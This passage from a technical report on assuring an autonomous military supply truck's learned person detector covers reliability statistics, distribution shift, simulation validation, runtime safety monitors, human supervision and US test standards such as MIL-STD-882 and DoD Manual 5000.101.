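The zero-failure bound leaves out everything that engineers learned before the trial, but a Bayesian calculation can include it. The assessor states how probable each possible failure rate seems before the trial (the prior) and updates those probabilities with the test results. However, few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape.

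Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only, for example, 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to autonomous cars. With prior confidence *θ* in a goal *ε*, and *n* clean miles or hours, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is no lower than

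*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ], if *p* is greater than *ε*.

The least favourable prior puts all the optimistic belief exactly at the goal and all the pessimistic belief just above *p*. These two values are as close together as the assessor's statement allows, so a test run without failures does the least to distinguish between them.

Zhao and colleagues set their target at the rate for American human drivers, 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. One who starts with 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million, so being conservative about a weak prior requires more miles than ignoring it.

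Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the truck's failure rate is at most a tenth of its limit. The formula then requires 83,000 clean hours, or 17 months with 20 trucks, instead of 300,000 hours. But a clean 90-day trial would raise the assessor's confidence that the truck meets the limit only from 90 to 91 per cent. To finish the trial at 95 per cent, the assessor would have to start at 94.3 per cent, so the accountable person would in effect be accepting the truck on the earlier evidence.

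If the truck fails once during testing, the calculation also needs a floor, which is the lowest failure rate anyone could believe such a truck has. With a floor of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that one failure raises the required testing from 83,000 hours to about a million.

The method therefore depends on the evidence for the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, verification of conventional safety subsystems and the record of similar systems. A simple bumper switch may well have such a record, but a new detector of soldiers does not. Littlewood and Strigini provide a way to check such claims. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, an observer who knows nothing else should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To justify 90 per cent, the supplier would need eight earlier detectors, all known to have met the same goal.

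*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Adelard's work for Dstl, says the method could reduce testing to a feasible level if prior confidence is relatively high. Some developers propose to build that confidence in stages, using each mishap-free period to justify a longer one. In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman objects that this exposes other road users to undue risk, and would rather build up the safety case than the test mileage. The objection also applies to the truck, because staged testing would expose the soldiers around it to such risk.

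### Why trials are rarely independent

Successive pictures are not independent, as SMIRK's clustered misses showed. At ten pictures a second, a 90-day trial produces about 518 million pictures, and a supplier who wrongly treated each one as an independent test could claim an error rate of six in a billion. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) treated adjacent frames of its drone footage as near-duplicates and did not split related frames between the training and test data.

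In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision of a safety classifier as one trial, however many camera samples feed it. Even then, they consider independence between trials "only approximate, at best". For the truck, the natural unit is the encounter. At one encounter every ten hours, the 90 days contain just 1,440. If all of them involve soldiers from one company in one uniform, the testing covers that uniform thoroughly but no others.

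Failures in separate encounters can also be linked. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a vehicle can move into conditions that its software handles badly and stay there, so that one mistake follows another. When they allowed for doubt about whether test outcomes are independent, they found that a clean run, with no failures, can sometimes justify less confidence than a run with a few. This can happen because a clean run also fits a system whose failures come in long bursts that have not yet begun, while a few isolated failures count against that explanation. They also found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, favourable results eventually lower it further.

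Poor records can weaken an otherwise well-run trial. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records errors without separating false alarms from misses, the conclusions can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. It is also hard to establish whether the system made the right decision, because when the truck brakes, nobody observes what would have happened if it had kept going.

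### When conditions change

Leaving even a rare condition out of the trial can invalidate its result. Suppose 1 per cent of the truck's encounters take place in smoke, which the trial did not include, and the detector misses half of the people there. The truck then fails in one encounter in 200, which is 50 times its limit, even if it never fails in other conditions.

Recent measurements suggest that losses of this size are realistic. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 pictures taken on clear days and tested them in other conditions. Overall accuracy fell by 50 to 63 per cent at night, and accuracy on people by 35 to 49 per cent. Fog reduced the overall score by at most 3 per cent, but that average hides a larger loss for people. The detector with the best clear-weather score, YOLO11m, found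 the following shares of the people in the pictures:

| Condition | People found |
|---|---|
| Clear day | 55% |
| Snow | 47% |
| Fog | 45% |
| Rain | 42% |
| Night | 36% |

These percentages are not estimates for the truck, which has several chances to detect each person and could be trained on night pictures. The test pictures also came from a different collection, so more than the weather and light changed. But a supplier who moves a truck from a test range to a foreign base would face the same combination of changes.

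The detector's confidence scores would not have given a warning. Mahin and colleagues found that YOLO11m's scores matched its accuracy at least as well at night as by day. Their measure includes only objects the detector reported, so a person the detector missed does not affect the result.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani found a more extreme loss in drones that search for missing people. When they darkened daytime pictures to about a twentieth of the original light, the level of a dim dusk, none of their three detectors found anyone. On 300 real night pictures, two of the 759 people were found. An operator cannot see this failure, because a picture in which the detector has missed everyone looks the same as an empty one.

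Better training narrows the performance gap between conditions. *GIFT* (2026) presents a method designed to generalise from one set of conditions to others, and its detector scored 76 per cent on clear days and 63.3 per cent on clear nights. The daytime figure would still overstate the detector's performance for a unit that drives at night.

A supplier can at least check whether conditions have changed. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a statistical test that compares two sets of pictures and estimates how likely a difference this large would be if both came from the same source. The truck's supplier could compare test pictures with those from the first week on a new base. But with enough pictures the test will also flag harmless differences, and with too few it may miss an important one, such as a new camouflage pattern.

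Confidence in a system's safety is hard to transfer from one place to another. Zhao and colleagues considered a car with 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support its target there. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the car is no less safe in a second city, it still needs about 19 million clean miles there, and if the assessor is only 80 per cent confident, it needs 170 million. The truck's assessor would likewise have to judge, at every new base, how much the earlier evidence applies.

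An enemy makes the problem worse, and more mileage cannot fix this. The bound holds only if conditions arise by chance with fairly stable frequencies. An enemy who discovers that the detector ignores people under a certain kind of sheet will use that sheet every time, so a weakness that appeared in one trial encounter in 100,000 may appear in most encounters that matter. The enemy may also put dummies on a road to stop the truck where it is easy to hit. Random trials reveal little about either tactic. Testers have to search for such weaknesses deliberately, and their findings cannot be converted into a failure rate.

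### When simulated runs count

Simulation is the obvious way to get more encounters. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

A simulated run can count as a trial only if the real truck would have behaved the same way. Suppose the supplier recreates 1,000 real encounters in a simulator and the outcomes agree every time. By the zero-failure bound, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 0.3 per cent of encounters, and the real truck might hit someone in those. A million clean simulated runs can therefore only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, which is 30 times the truck's limit. To reduce the possible disagreement to one in 10,000, the supplier needs 30,000 matched real encounters. If the real truck stopped in all of them, they would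 support the claim without a simulator.

The supplier can avoid this circle when a well-tested theory connects a few measurements to many cases. For example, engineers can measure a vehicle's stopping distance at several speeds and loads and calculate the rest with known margins. They have no such theory to predict whether a detector will respond to a computer-generated soldier as it would to a real one.

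Validating the simulator therefore requires more than checking that its images look realistic. The supplier must show that simulated encounters occur in the same proportions as real ones, that the detector makes the same errors on matched real and simulated scenes in each important condition, and that the simulated truck brakes like the real one. Agreement on average is not enough, because a simulator can be accurate by day and wrong at dusk.

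In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's experiment, tests on artificially darkened pictures correctly showed that the detectors would fail at night. Training the detectors on milder artificial darkness then raised the share of people they found in the darkest artificial pictures by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to real night pictures. A supplier who tested only in simulation would have reported a gain that did not exist in the field.

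Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare. Successful simulated runs can still contribute to the prior in a conservative Bayesian calculation, as Zhao and colleagues propose, with an allowance for doubts about the simulator. In *Project Zeus*, a demonstration at Radnor Range in Wales in October 2023, the Ministry of Defence and its industry partners used a synthetic version of a live range to generate evidence about autonomous systems and validated that evidence in live environments. Live tests of the truck would have to include the difficult conditions, because a simulator is most likely to be wrong there.

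### Targets that testing can support alone

The table shows how many hours of testing without a failure are needed to support each limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, assuming that the trial is representative and its outcomes are independent.

| Limit on failures per hour | Clean hours needed | Time for 20 trucks at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 2 days |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 19 days |
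| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 51 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 51,000 years |

For a fleet of this size, testing alone can easily support a failure rate of 10⁻³ and, with longer testing, 10⁻⁴. Penny and colleagues' limit of about 10⁵ hours between failures is reasonable for air traffic software that runs continuously at many sites, but too high for 20 trucks. Prior evidence helps most when the target is modest. In an example for vehicles in restricted places, such as farms, Zhao and colleagues found that supporting a limit of 10⁻³ failures per mile took fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure when the prior was strong, and two to three times as many without such a prior.

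Other fields have accepted similar limits. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developers claimed. IEC 61508, one of the standards already adopted under Def Stan 00-055, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

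Measured failure rates are still useful where testing can supply them. Ashmore (2014), of Dstl, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measured software reliability is important for showing that risks are ALARP, although it is unlikely to be practical in every case. A supplier with a measured failure rate can work out how much a fence or a lower speed would reduce expected casualties, and so whether it is worth the cost.

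With 90 days and 20 trucks, the supplier should plan around the 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour that a trial without failures can support. The remaining factor of 20 has to come from strong earlier evidence, a safety monitor that makes the detector's target less demanding, or restrictions that keep people out of the truck's path. The ministry could also accept a higher risk. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones because the sophisticated design that protects troops from the enemy also makes faults more likely. Even if the ministry accepted a higher risk, the trial would not have shown that the truck meets 10⁻⁵ per hour.

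## Limiting the harm a learned component can do

A clean 90-day trial still leaves a 20-fold gap, so the supplier needs to make the truck's safety depend less on the detector, as the Military Aviation Authority advises for aircraft. A conventionally built safety monitor can stop the truck when the detector misses someone, and limits on where and how fast the truck drives can reduce the number of people it might hit.

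### How a safety monitor works

Suppose the truck carries a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest solid object ahead. The scanner cannot distinguish a person from a crate. A short conventional program repeats the following loop many times a second:

1. **Sense.** It reads the distance from the scanner and the speed from the wheels.
2. **Compare.** It calculates how much room the truck needs. With the response time, wet-gravel braking and clearance assumed earlier, a truck moving at *v* metres per second needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/5 + 5 metres. That is 30 metres at 10 metres per second and 12.5 metres at half that speed.
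3. **Override.** If the object is closer than this, the program cuts the drive and applies the brakes, whatever the detector reports.
4. **Recover.** It holds the truck still until the path has been clear for a few seconds, then hands control back.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes an arrangement for uncrewed aircraft under ASTM F3269, an American standard. Conventional software, certified separately, checks whether the learned component can be trusted, and if not, a switch passes control to a fallback. An engineer can trace every line of the conventional software to a requirement.

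They add that the switch must not jolt the vehicle or flip back and forth. If the truck's monitor released the brakes as soon as the truck had slowed enough, the truck would speed up again and approach the person in a series of lurches.

### What the monitor saves in testing

The truck hits a person only if the detector fails and the monitor then misses the same person. If the detector fails dangerously *λ* times an hour and the monitor misses a fraction *m* of those failures, the truck fails *λm* times an hour. If *m* is 1 in 100, the detector can fail dangerously 10⁻³ times an hour and the truck will still meet its limit of 10⁻⁵. By the zero-failure bound, the supplier needs about 3,000 hours without a dangerous detector failure to support that rate, which takes 20 trucks 19 days instead of five years.

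The supplier must also show that the scanner fails to stop the truck no more than 1 time in 100. By the same bound, the scanner must stop the truck in 299 staged challenges in a row. At one challenge every two minutes, one truck can complete them in about ten hours.

| Detector failures the monitor misses | Failures allowed to the detector per hour | Clean hours needed | Clean challenges needed |
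|---|---|---|---|
| All (no monitor) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | None |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻² | 300 | 2,995 |

Each of the two bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the supplier can have at least 90 per cent confidence that both hold. To reach 95 per cent, it can test each bound to 97.5 per cent. That takes about 3,700 hours and 368 challenges, and adds four or five days.

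When the monitor stops the truck for someone the detector missed, testers have to record a detector failure even though nobody is hurt, and the detector's hours no longer count as failure-free. The calculation also assigns the truck's whole limit to the two sensors. If the supplier reserves half of it for the brakes and everything else, the trial doubles to 6,000 hours, which still fits within 90 days.

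### When both sensors fail together

The fraction *m* is the monitor's miss rate when the detector has failed, which can be much higher than its ordinary miss rate. Dust, for example, can hide a soldier from the camera and also scatter the scanner's beam. Suppose the scanner misses 1 per cent of people in clear air and half of them in dust, and a fifth of the detector's failures happen in dust. Then *m* is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 1 in 10. With that miss rate, the truck fails about 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is ten times its limit.

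If testers stage challenges by switching off the detector and putting dummies on a clear track, they measure only the scanner's ordinary miss rate, not its miss rate in scenes where the detector fails. They should find those scenes and challenge the scanner there. Waiting for them to arise by chance would take too long, since a detector that fails 10⁻³ times an hour produces only about three failures in 3,000 hours.

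Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each find 90 per cent of objects, a majority vote finds 99.1 per cent. But if an object was missing from the training data, all five may miss it. They suggest giving the monitor a different type of input and its own computer. In dust, radar would suit the truck better than a laser scanner, although radar gives a coarser picture.

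### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

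*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace added three monitors that estimate the aircraft's position without the network. One uses GPS, another finds the painted line by conventional image processing, and the third uses measured accelerations. The system uses the monitor with the highest confidence and commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. To provoke failures, the engineers trained the network only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the loop works, but Cofer gives no failure rates, so a supplier could not take a value of *m* from the paper.

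The mix of monitors matters because a common cause can make the network and a monitor fail together. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden centreline markings among the causes of an aircraft leaving a wet runway while taxiing at dusk. Hidden markings would defeat both the network and the image-processing monitor, but not GPS. A military user must also expect an enemy to jam GPS. If that happened while the markings were hidden, only the acceleration monitor would be left, and its error grows with time.

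A monitor that uses the network's internal values is even less independent. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, derived rules from internal values that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. Of 11,108 test pictures, 82.1 per cent passed a check based on these rules. The network chose the correct position band, out of five, for 62.4 per cent of all pictures and 65.8 per cent of those that passed. For heading, accuracy was 70 per cent for all pictures and 76 per cent for those that passed.

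These figures imply that the check removed only about a quarter of the wrong positions, and that the network had been right about more than two-fifths of the pictures the check rejected. The comparison is a little harsh on the check, since its rules are meant to detect errors of a certain size, not wrong bands. Still, the truck's monitor has to catch 99 per cent of the detector's failures.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then put these rates into a mathematical model of taxiing, in which the aircraft takes a new picture whenever the check fails and aborts after repeated failures. In the model, the check reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway, and aborts were very rare. But the model assumes that each picture's result is independent of the others, so the chance of ten failures in a row is only about 3 in 100 million. In reality, if low sun makes one picture fail the check, the next nine will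 probably fail too.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The best-known military example of such a monitor checks a human pilot's flying. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness or become disoriented in hard manoeuvres, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes ground collisions as the leading cause of F-16 fatalities. Automatic ground-collision avoidance compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, if it predicts a collision, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

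The X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, applies the same idea to learned software. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. As the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The school left the trips unchanged when it installed learned software in 2022. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that the risk of each test was "no greater than just normally flying an F-16".

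The trips stayed the same, so engineers could change the rest quickly. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. In under a year, the team went from installing the software to flying mock dogfights against crewed F-16s at distances down to 2,000 feet.

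The safety pilots never had to disengage the software during the dogfights. Even if that were true of all 21 flights, the zero-failure bound would allow a true intervention rate of up to 13 per cent of flights. Kohler also does not report how often the automatic trips fired. The result is therefore better evidence for the whole arrangement, including the safety pilots and automatic trips, than for the learned pilot alone.

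Flight tests continued in 2026. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that AI agents made 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight X-62A flights. In *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, Bennet (2026) describes two parallel programmes in which the aircraft followed AI commands within limits set by users. In July, the US defence research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted fleet F-16 with a human "on the loop", supervising and able to step in.

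A safety trip takes control away completely. Singletary and colleagues built a gentler monitor called Guardrails, which blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − *b*) × pilot's command + *b* × backup command, where *b* = e^(−*βh*)

Here *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and *β* sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. Far from any limit, *h* is large, *b* is almost zero and the pilot has full control. When *βh* is 0.7, the two commands have about equal weight. When the margin reaches zero, *b* is 1 and the backup takes over.

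In September 2024, pilots flew 14 test points over five flights and tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. Guardrails held every limit except g-force, which the aircraft exceeded by a fraction of a g because it responds to commands with a slight delay. The mathematical guarantee depends on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. A similar monitor for the truck would depend on a braking model that might be wrong on ice.

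A human flew the aircraft in all these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related monitor to supervise a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Errors that a monitor cannot see

Engineers can write down limits for height, speed, position and distance, which conventional instruments can measure, but they cannot do the same for a wrong label or bad advice.

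| Learned function | What a simple monitor can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people in front of the truck | Speed and distance to any solid object | Whether the object is a person |
| Flying an aircraft | Height, speed, boundary, g-force | Whether the manoeuvre is a wise one |
| Recommending a route | Whether the route stays in the permitted area | Whether an ambush is likely there |
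| Identifying a target | Whether it is inside the permitted zone | Whether it is a civilian vehicle |

Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They probably cannot for target identification, because a monitor that recognised civilian vehicles would need to be about as capable as the component it checked. The supplier would then have to build a second safety argument as difficult as the first.

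The truck avoids this problem because its monitor doesn't need to identify what is ahead. If the truck stops for every solid object, it stops for people, except those lying below the scanner's beam. However, it also stops for bushes. This is acceptable on a well-kept base road, but on an overgrown track the truck might hardly move.

### When stopping is dangerous

The monitor's simplest action is to halt the truck, but a halted truck is not always safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor stops the truck needlessly once every ten hours, and that each stop on a road under fire has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. Needless stops would then cause 10⁻⁵ deaths an hour, as many as the truck's entire limit would allow if every failure to stop killed someone. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that monitors that intervene too readily can make the wider system unsafe, and that an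 enemy might trigger them deliberately.

They list milder responses, such as correcting the course or reducing speed, chosen according to how serious the problem is and how quickly the vehicle must react. TaxiNet's slow command, for example, shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. The truck could likewise slow to a crawl when its scanner detects something uncertain at long range, and stop only if the object is still there at close range.

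Some vehicles cannot halt safely. A ship that cuts its engines keeps moving and then drifts, and an aircraft in flight must still fly somewhere. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. A selector predicts where both routes lead before choosing one. Engineers tried the system with an intentionally defective network, though Cofer gives no success rate. Such a backup is much more complex than a brake, and the supplier must assure it to the level required for the hazard.

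### Restrictions on use

Operating restrictions reduce harm even when no device notices a failure. If the base closes the truck's route to people on foot and encounters fall from one every ten hours to one every 100, the same detector fails a tenth as often per hour. Halving the truck's speed to 5 metres per second gives the detector 55 pictures instead of ten in which to find a person, and makes any collision less severe. The lower speed does not help much in detecting a soldier under a camouflage net, because the net hides the soldier in all 55 pictures.

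Test teams usually combine several restrictions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of flight-testing a learned autopilot near another aircraft. A human pilot flies to and from the test range, and the autopilot flies only inside the range. The team tries every scenario in simulation first and adds distance between the aircraft so that a safety pilot has room to recover.

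*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) proposes a "crawl, walk, run" approach for ships. A vessel starts under close human control in a narrow set of conditions, and its operators relax the limits as evidence accumulates. The paper draws on IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that sorts AI into three classes. Class 3 covers AI whose risk no known method can reduce to an acceptable level. Barker and colleagues would use such AI for a safety function only with restricted operating conditions, conventional checks and a fallback.

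Their worked example, which they place in class 2, is a collision-avoidance system with a fixed camera network and a separate radar. They propose a method and report no trials. Moving from walking to running also needs new evidence, because thousands of hours at walking pace on a fenced route provide little evidence about a truck that drives at 10 metres per second among troops.

Restrictions only work if people follow them. A commander who urgently needs ammunition may ignore a speed limit in a manual, and Def Stan 00-056 ranks instructions well below engineering controls. The supplier should therefore build the speed cap and the route boundary into the monitor, where both are easy to check, and specify who may change them.

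### Human supervision

A remote supervisor can prevent a collision only by noticing the problem while the truck still has room to stop. If the supervisor needs two seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, a truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres in that time. To stop it safely, the supervisor must spot a person 50 metres away, but the detector cannot make out people beyond 40 metres. At 3 metres per second, about 14 metres is enough.

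Keeping the supervisor attentive is harder, because dangerous failures are rare. If a truck's detector fails dangerously 10⁻³ times an hour, a supervisor who watches that truck for 2,000 hours a year sees about two such failures. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst, which are watching for rare events and taking over suddenly with skills they seldom practise.

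A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved several of these weaknesses. An Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. US investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it was disabled while the computer was driving.

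The X-62A's safety pilots are a poor precedent for the truck. They are highly trained, sit in the aircraft with their own view outside, and expect the software to misbehave during a short flight. The truck's supervisor would probably watch the same camera picture that the detector uses, so dust would obscure the view for both.

The supplier should measure the supervisor's miss rate rather than assume 1 in 100 or any other figure. Testers could stage detector failures without warning during ordinary shifts and count how often the supervisor stops the truck in time. Even 59 successes in a row would support only a claim that the supervisor misses no more than 1 failure in 20.

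## American operational testing of AI-enabled systems

An operational test is a trial of a production-like system with real users in realistic conditions, run independently of the developer. It can measure what a supplier would otherwise have to assume, such as how often a bored supervisor fails to stop an autonomous truck. American programmes rely on these tests for much of what British programmes put in their safety cases.

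American military programs divide the work of assessing a system between two groups. System safety engineers follow MIL-STD-882 to list the hazards and record who accepted each remaining risk. Operational testers judge whether the system is effective, meaning ordinary troops can accomplish their mission with it, and suitable, meaning they can operate, maintain and support it safely in the field. Neither group has to produce a single argument that the whole system is safe for a given use.

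### Hazard tracking under MIL-STD-882

The US military has used versions of MIL-STD-882 since 1969. As of September 2026, the current version is Change 1 to revision E, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A working group has identified 62 gaps in the standard, according to a briefing by DeLuca (2024), and the Air Force may prepare a revision F.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* sets out eight steps for managing hazards. Engineers document their approach, identify the hazards, assess their risks, choose measures to reduce them, apply those measures and verify that they work. The appropriate official then accepts the remaining risk, and the programme manages it for the rest of the system's life. Each hazard has an entry in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can access. The entry records the possible accident, the measures taken, the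 evidence that they worked and the acceptance of the remaining risk.

For the truck, one entry would be "fails to stop for a person". Because this could kill someone, it belongs in the most severe category, catastrophic, and its risk level then depends on its probability. The figures below come from an example scale in the standard's appendix.

| Probability level | Meaning for one item | Example figure | Risk level for a possible death |
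|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | 10⁻¹ or more | High |
| Probable | Will occur several times | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | High |
| Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | High |
| Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Serious |
| Improbable | So unlikely that it may never occur | Below 10⁻⁶ | Medium |

The programme chooses the exposure that the probability refers to, and must document its choice. If it counts per hour of driving, a truck that just meets its limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour is rated "remote", and the risk is Serious. Over a life of 20,000 hours, the same truck has an 18 per cent chance of failing to stop at least once, which is "frequent" on the example scale and makes the risk High. To be rated Serious on that basis, the truck could fail no more than 5 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is 200 times stricter than its limit.

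Assessing hazards one at a time can also hide the total risk. Suppose the truck has 40 hazards, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone during the truck's life. Each hazard's probability is "remote" and its risk is Serious. Together they have about a 2 per cent chance of killing someone, which would be "probable" and High if anyone assessed them as one hazard. A safety case with a claim about the whole truck would at least prompt a reviewer to add them up.

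American programmes can also trade safety against time more freely than the British ALARP test allows. When American engineers cannot eliminate a hazard, they should reduce its risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". An American programme could therefore leave out a second sensor that would delay the truck by six months, if the right official accepted the risk. To do the same, a British supplier would have to show that the delay was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

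For software, engineers also judge how much control the software has, according to a briefing by NDIA, an American defence industry association. Software with autonomous control falls into the highest category. The control category and the severity of the hazard together give a criticality index, which sets the "level of rigor", or how thoroughly the developer must analyse and test the software. If the developer does not complete this work, the programme assigns a risk level from a table.

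At the highest index, the tasks include design analysis, code analysis and in-depth safety testing. As under DO-178C, a developer could complete the code analysis without learning whether the truck stops for a sentry standing still.

The American document closest to a safety case is the safety assessment report, which summarises the hazards and their risks before a test or delivery. It is an optional task in MIL-STD-882, so the contractor writes it only if the contract calls for it. An auditor can find who accepted which risk and when more quickly in a hazard log than in a long argument. But the layout of a log doesn't show when ten entries all rest on the same test report, and if the people who labelled the pictures overlooked soldiers lying down, all ten are wrong.

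### The test manual for AI-enabled systems

Operational testers have had rules for learned components since 9 December 2024, when the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issued the manual, which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems regardless of how the department buys them. It concentrates on supervised learning, where test methods are most mature.

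The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until suitable procedures exist. It therefore covers the truck's detector, but would not cover a truck that learned to steer by trial and error or a language model that planned its routes. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the manual also requires test plans to account for hallucinations, a fault associated with generative models.

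There is no sign that the department has amended or replaced the manual. As of June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU) showed no change to the parent policy, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Change is likely, however, because the test office (DOT&E) announced plans in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

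**Four kinds of data set.** The manual separates data by purpose and by who may see it:

| Data set | Who has it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Fitting the model's weights |
| Validation | Developers | Checking the learning and tuning its settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | Finding the trained model's abilities and limits |
| Independent test | Testers only | Judging performance in operational conditions |

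"Test data" has a third meaning here, different from those in EASA's paper and JSP 936. The American independent test set is closest to JSP 936's verification data. A multinational truck programme would need to define these terms in its contract.

The independent set must share no items with the other three sets. It must represent operational conditions, draw on existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data. It may contain real images, artificial images or both. The programme manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the data, and the testers withhold the independent set from developers.

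A rule that training and test sets share no items is weak for video, because successive frames are nearly identical. The truck's testers should therefore split the data by exercise rather than by frame.

Keeping the test pictures secret also protects the test less each time results are reported. Suppose the testers report that the detector missed 12 of 400 kneeling soldiers, and the developers retrain it and submit it again. After several rounds, the developers have fitted the model to the hidden pictures without seeing any of them. The manual suggests adding to the independent set over time, which is a partial remedy. New pictures help most if the testers keep some of them for a final check and report no results from them beforehand.

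A data card is a short document explaining where the data came from, how people labelled them and what they are for. A model card gives the model's intended uses, its limits and its measured performance in relevant conditions. The truck's data card might state that 95 per cent of the pictures were taken in daylight and that one team labelled them all. Its model card might give separate miss rates for day and dusk.

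A British safety case would use the miss rates as direct evidence and the data card as backing evidence. But a model card can list a 10 per cent miss rate for people at dusk without anyone having to explain why the truck is still safe.

Cards are only summaries, so testers also need the underlying material. The manual tells them to work with the programme manager to get contractual access to the training data, the model's structure and weights, and the supplier's safety documents. If the contract omits this access, the buyer may have to pay extra for it later or go without.

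Testers must define what makes a test adequate, and the manual suggests two kinds of measure. The first is how much the test data differ from the training data, and the second is whether the test data contain the combinations of features that occur in the field.

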